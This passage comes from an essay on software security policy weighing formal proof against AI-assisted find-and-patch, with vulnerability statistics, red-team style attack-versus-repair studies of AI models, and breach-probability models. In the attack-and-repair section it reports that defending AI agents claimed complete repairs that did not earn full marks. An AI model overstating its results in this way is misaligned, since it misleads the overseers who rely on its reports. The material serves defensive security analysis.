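Governments can also encourage verification through their own purchases. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, EU countries must consider a product's compliance when they buy it, and any buyer may set stricter requirements. For instance, a ministry could require a verified parser in every new gateway. When a large customer pays for a proof, it becomes available to smaller customers who could not have afforded it.

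American purchasing law has already led to a payment over insecure software. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle claims that it had sold federal agencies machines with software vulnerabilities and misrepresented their security. The government did not have to show that anyone had attacked the machines. A supplier that claims to have verified its product could face a similar case if the proof covers much less than the buyer was told.

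Insurance has had less influence on how companies write software. Insurers normally cover the company that uses a program, and set the premium according to that company's backups, login controls and past losses. A discount for using verified software would benefit the software's maker only indirectly, if enough customers switched to it. There is little sign that insurers offer such discounts, and they don't have years of claims data to price them. Much of the harm from software failures is also uninsured. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike failure cost large American companies $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10–20% of it.

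### Small firms, checklists and courts

A proof costs the same however few customers a company has. If the program in the numerical example had 100 customers and the same risk per customer, the proof would save $300,000 and still cost $5 million, so a law requiring it would waste money. Small companies can avoid most of this cost by using verified components that others have paid for, which is another reason for governments to fund the verification of popular libraries before requiring proofs from everyone.

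Volunteers have a stronger complaint, because they earn nothing from the software and could stop publishing it. Both European laws have exemptions that address this. The liability directive does not apply to open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and the Cyber Resilience Act generally exempts projects that do not make money from their software. The Act places lighter duties on organisations that support important open-source projects, and they cannot be fined. A manufacturer that puts a free library into its product becomes responsible for it, and must tell the maintainers about any vulnerability it finds there and share any fix it has written. Companies that earn money from the library therefore bear the cost, but they do not have to pay for a proof, so the free-riding problem remains.

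The history of Common Criteria, an international system for certifying secure products, gives some support to the worry about box-ticking. It has seven levels of assurance, and even the highest requires formal proofs about the design but not about the code. One version of the INTEGRITY operating system was certified at the sixth level in 2008, and Heiser lists INTEGRITY among the commercial systems that have had critical vulnerabilities. A rule that rewarded "formal verification" without specifying what must be proved would also invite box-ticking, because a company could qualify by proving only that its program never crashes on an empty file. Regulators could instead adopt Keles's rule of naming the proved properties, and require the proof to apply to the product as sold. They could also copy ARIA and pay people to attack the verified product.

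To address critics' doubts that judges can evaluate a machine-checked proof, an expert for either side could rerun the checker and tell the court whether the proof is valid. Aviation regulators already accept such evidence. Since 2011 their rules have allowed a formal proof to replace some of the tests that flight software needs, and Airbus had already used proofs this way on the A380. The harder dispute would be over the specification. In the Wi-Fi case, experts could have agreed that the theorem about the handshake was true, but the court would still have had to decide whether a reasonable manufacturer should have noticed that the theorem did not cover reinstalling the key.

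## Whether proof can keep ahead of AI-assisted attack

The argument for proving software correct rather than patching it assumes that AI is making attacks easy everywhere and that people can't repair software fast enough to keep up. The 2026 figures support the assumption about repair better than the one about attacks.

### Discovery has grown faster than attack

By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs published that year. The site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI. AI models have become much better at such searches. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, their scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching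 an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

Microsoft's monthly security updates grew even faster, from an average of about 100 advisories a month before June to 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Attackers had already exploited three of September's flaws and one of October's, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.

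Attackers are exploiting more flaws, but a smaller share of those published. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* puts the share at about 1.4%, down from 1.9% in the first half of 2025. At those rates, attackers would exploit 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with about 900 of the 2025 total. Additions to CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities grew by 37% over a year in which published flaws grew by 105%. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so the yearly rate is about two-thirds higher.

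Exploitation has therefore risen by perhaps a third to two-thirds while discovery has doubled. The falling share of published flaws that are exploited is weak evidence that attackers are struggling, because defenders find most of these flaws, and publishing more lowers the share even if attackers change nothing. Flaws that attackers find with AI and keep secret don't appear in any of these counts until someone notices the attack.

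Google's researchers attribute the rise mainly to quick attacks on flaws that already have patches. They think attackers may be using AI to compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what the patch fixed (Greig, 2026, *Google*). If so, every published patch helps attackers target people who have not installed it yet.

### The Glasswing backlog

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model so they can search for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and publishes running totals. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and the November figures from Anthropic (2026).

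| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, maintainers received about 650 reports a month and patched about 100. The patched share rose from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a harsher figure, 217 fixes for 37,966 findings. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that both numbers are accurate but make a poor comparison. The 217 are entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include patches by maintainers who never answered the report. Most of the 37,966 findings are candidates that nobody has checked. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its tone.

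Some of the reports in the backlog are probably false. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without outside review, mostly at the projects' request. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports. They rejected 19 and rated the other six as low severity. Each false report still takes a maintainer's time. Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues.

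Other people also find the same flaws while the reports wait. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in early September to more than 1,650 in early November. If independent researchers can rediscover these flaws, attackers can too. Starting in 2027, Anthropic will therefore publish details after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, instead of 90 (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Unless maintainers speed up, more flaws will become public before a patch exists.

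### AI-assisted repair

AI can write patches as well as reports. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, tested systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help. In the final, described in *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 C and Java software projects with 63 planted flaws. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

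A patch earned up to six points and an input that triggered a flaw up to two, because a patch is more useful to a developer. Late entries lost up to half their points, and inaccurate entries lowered a team's score. The organisers tested each patch against every team's attack inputs, so a patch that stopped only one version of an attack could fail. DARPA announced that the teams together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

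The competition showed that automatic repair works on real codebases, even with the models of mid-2025. However, the organisers based most of the planted flaws on past ones, and the scored projects came with fuzz tests that gave the systems a starting point. The systems' task also ended once a patch passed the tests, whereas in practice a maintainer still has to review and release it.

Mozilla's work on Firefox is the best example of the whole process. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas et al., 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025. Mozilla then used Mythos and other models in the month when it fixed 423 security bugs, more than in the previous 15 months combined.

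Few software owners could match this, because Mozilla has paid engineers and can send updates automatically to most of its users. The numbers also don't show that Firefox is running out of flaws. Opus 4.6 clearly left many for stronger models to find, and the number found by the next generation of models will be better evidence.

### Attack and repair on the same flaws

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026), Heldt, Turk and colleagues directly tested whether AI is better at attack or repair. They gave AI systems 209 publicly known memory-safety flaws and asked them to attack and repair each one. An attack succeeded if its input triggered the failure, which is easier than taking control of a machine. A repair succeeded if the patched program compiled and the failure no longer occurred.

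| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

Two models were better at attack than at repair. The third was better at repair, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. With the same supporting software, GPT-5.5 attacked 40 more flaws than GPT-5.3-Codex but repaired only three more.

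Public flaws may have been in the models' training data, so Heldt and colleagues also built five test environments without public solutions. Some contained real vulnerabilities that the researchers had reported privately and nobody had patched yet. Seven AI systems had three hours for each task, and graders scored their work from 0 to 1. Repair scored higher than attack in two environments, by 0.17 and 0.06, and attack scored higher in the other three, by 0.19, 0.33 and 0.52. In two of those three, no system scored above 0 on repair. On a separate set of cryptographic tasks, repair scored higher in both environments.

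In another test, an attacker and a defender took turns, and the attacker could read each patch. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. However, a patch that broke the program also counted as a win for the attacker, and the rounds were not independent because they continued the same sessions. A more useful result is that after a defender had stopped the original exploit, a different exploit worked in 92 of 524 checks (18%), though some of these checks were on unfinished patches.

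The defending agents also overstated their success. In nine of the 12 cases where an agent said it had completely repaired a flaw in a nonpublic environment, its work did not receive full marks. A machine-checked proof of the repair would help with both problems if its specification excluded the other exploits.

The study covers five environments that the researchers chose because they had expertise in them, and it scored the two roles by different rules. Its results therefore can't show which side AI helps more in general, but they are evidence against the idea that anyone who can find a flaw with AI can also repair it reliably.

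### A simple model of a breach

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a system has *k* unknown flaws, any of which would let an attacker in, and an attacker finds each one before its repair with probability *p*. If the discoveries are independent, the chance of a breach is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The table starts from 100 flaws and a *p* of 2%. Its last column shows what happens if better AI makes *p* five times higher.

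| Defender's action | *k* | *p* | Chance of a breach | With *p* five times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 2% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| patch twice as fast | 100 | 1% | 63% | 99% |
| find and patch half the flaws first | 50 | 2% | 64% | 99% |
| prove half the code free of such flaws | 50 | 2% | 64% | 99% |
| the same, but attackers search the other half twice as hard | 50 | 4% | 87% | over 99.9% |
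| patch or prove away 90% of the flaws | 10 | 2% | 18% | 65% |
| prove all the exposed code free of such flaws | 0 | – | 0% | 0% |

Patching twice as fast reduces the chance of a breach about as much as removing half the flaws, because that chance depends almost entirely on *p* × *k*. Neither helps much when there are many flaws. To keep the chance of a breach below 5%, the defender can leave at most two flaws when *p* is 2%, and none when it is 10%.

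Only the last row stays the same however good attackers become. It requires a proof that covers all the exposed code, and its zero applies only to the kinds of flaw that the proof excludes. The table is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that attackers find each flaw independently. If they tend to find several at once, they succeed on fewer occasions for the same total number of discoveries.

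### One gap and slow deployment

An attacker needs only one gap to break into the system in the table, but needs one in every layer of a system with several. This weakens the common argument that attackers need only one gap while defenders have to close them all and then install the repairs. If an attacker must break through two independent layers with ten flaws each, and *p* is 2%, the chance of success is 18% × 18%, or about 3%. Patching can therefore be good enough for well-layered software, and it works even better if one of the layers is a verified kernel.

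Deployment is a more serious problem, and it affects Ammann's claim in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that better models help both sides about equally. Suppose an attacker finds a given flaw at a rate of *a* per month, the defender finds it at a rate of *r*, and installing the repair takes another *T* months. The defender has to find the flaw first, and the attacker must then fail to find it during the *T* months. This gives

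$$p = 1-\frac{r}{a+r}\,e^{-aT}$$

With *a* = 0.002, *r* = 0.098 and *T* = 2, *p* is 2.4%. Now suppose AI makes both sides search faster but installation still takes two months:

| Speed of both searches | *p* |
|---|---|
| as before | 2.4% |
| 10 times faster | 5.8% |
| 100 times faster | 34% |

So even if AI speeds up the search for flaws equally for both sides, the attacker gains as long as installing patches stays slow. If installation sped up by the same factor, *p* would stay at 2.4%. The formula probably understates the danger, since an attacker can study a published patch instead of searching for the flaw.

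Slow installation also leaves more known flaws open as the number of patches grows. An organisation that used all the affected Microsoft products and took two months to install each patch would have had about 200 fixes waiting to be installed before June. At October's rate, it would have about 2,800.

Defenders have some advantages that the formula leaves out. They can search code before releasing it, and Glasswing gave some of them access to Mythos before it was public. That head start may be short. In the nonpublic environments that Heldt and colleagues built, the openly available model GLM-5.3 averaged 0.59 for attack, close to Claude Opus 5's 0.60.

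A verified program also has to reach its users, but it may not need replacing as often. A machine that can be updated only once a year will always be many patches behind. Installing a verified component would protect that machine from a whole class of flaws until the component changes.

### Running out of flaws

The best argument for find-and-patch is that a program contains a finite number of flaws, so a good enough search will eventually find them all. Cisco's security researchers at Talos expect the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through old code. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove a theorem that makes the idea precise. Their subject is attacks on AI systems, but the mathematics also fits software flaws. If there are *N* flaws, and defenders find and repair each remaining one with a probability of at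 least ε per month, then

$$\Pr[\text{a flaw remains after } t \text{ months}] \le N(1-\varepsilon)^t$$

If a program has 1,000 flaws and each has a 5% chance of being found per month, it takes about 19 years to be 99% sure that none is left. If AI raises the monthly chance to 50%, it takes 17 months. This is a good reason to take the argument more seriously than before AI.

However, the theorem assumes that every repair works and that later updates don't undo it. The experiment by Heldt and colleagues casts doubt on the first assumption. Developers also keep adding code. If they introduce ten flaws a month and defenders find half of the existing ones each month, the program will settle at about 20 flaws, which gives a 33% chance of a breach when *p* is 2%. When the set of possible attacks keeps growing, Majumdar and Chavan prove only that defenders eventually stop each attack, and there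 may never be a time when they have stopped them all.

The defender's tools may also have no chance of finding a flaw that the attacker's tools could find. Livshits (2026) argues in *LLMs + Security = Trouble* that a failed search is weak evidence that no flaw exists, because the search may not have reached it. An attacker with a stronger model or more computing power could still find it. The two rounds of searching in Firefox fit this argument. The case for find-and-patch is therefore strongest for old, stable code that its owner can search repeatedly with the best models and update quickly. There is little sign so far of the levelling off that Talos expects, since Microsoft's total was still rising in October.

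### Ending the search with proof

ARIA and Galois argue that proof is better because it ends the search, as the last row of the breach table illustrates. Galois overstates this when it calls proving a system correct "the last patch you need", because seL4 needed security patches in July 2026 despite its proofs, and a program that changes needs a new proof. Livshits adds that people remain the weak point, because programmers who rely on AI tend to accept whatever it proposes, which could include a specification they haven't read carefully.

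AI has made proofs much faster to write. The theorems about 123 libraries and the Signal binary each took weeks. Ammann also cites a 2025 test with over 12,000 specifications, in which ordinary AI models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, but only 44% and 27% in two others. The models were given the specifications, however, and did not have to write them.

Proof projects depend on the same maintainers as find-and-patch does. When a proof attempt exposes a flaw, a maintainer still has to accept the fix, and thousands of other reports may already be waiting. A proof submitted with the patch could make the fix easier to review, because the maintainer could rerun the checker instead of looking for further exploits.

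### Attackers who move to unproved code

The most common objection to proving only some software is that attackers will target the rest. As the fifth row of the breach table shows, attackers with a fixed amount of time could skip the half of the code that has proofs and spend twice as long searching the other half, so the proofs would achieve almost nothing. Patching half the flaws throughout the code avoids this problem because attackers don't know which parts to skip.

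But AI makes it less realistic to assume that attackers' effort is fixed. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that agents can probe thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, so attackers can profit even when most attempts fail. Such attackers would search the unproved half thoroughly anyway. Proving the other half would then remove its flaws without making the rest much more dangerous, though 50 flaws would still be far too many.

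Another weakness of the objection is that some code is less useful to an attacker than other code. DARPA's red team, for instance, controlled the quadcopter's Linux system but could not get past seL4 to disrupt the flight. Attackers who move to unproved code gain little if verified code separates it from anything valuable, though they can still steal whatever is on their side of the boundary or misuse the messages that cross it. A team that can prove only a tenth of a system should therefore start with the code that separates the system's parts, and keep patching the rest.
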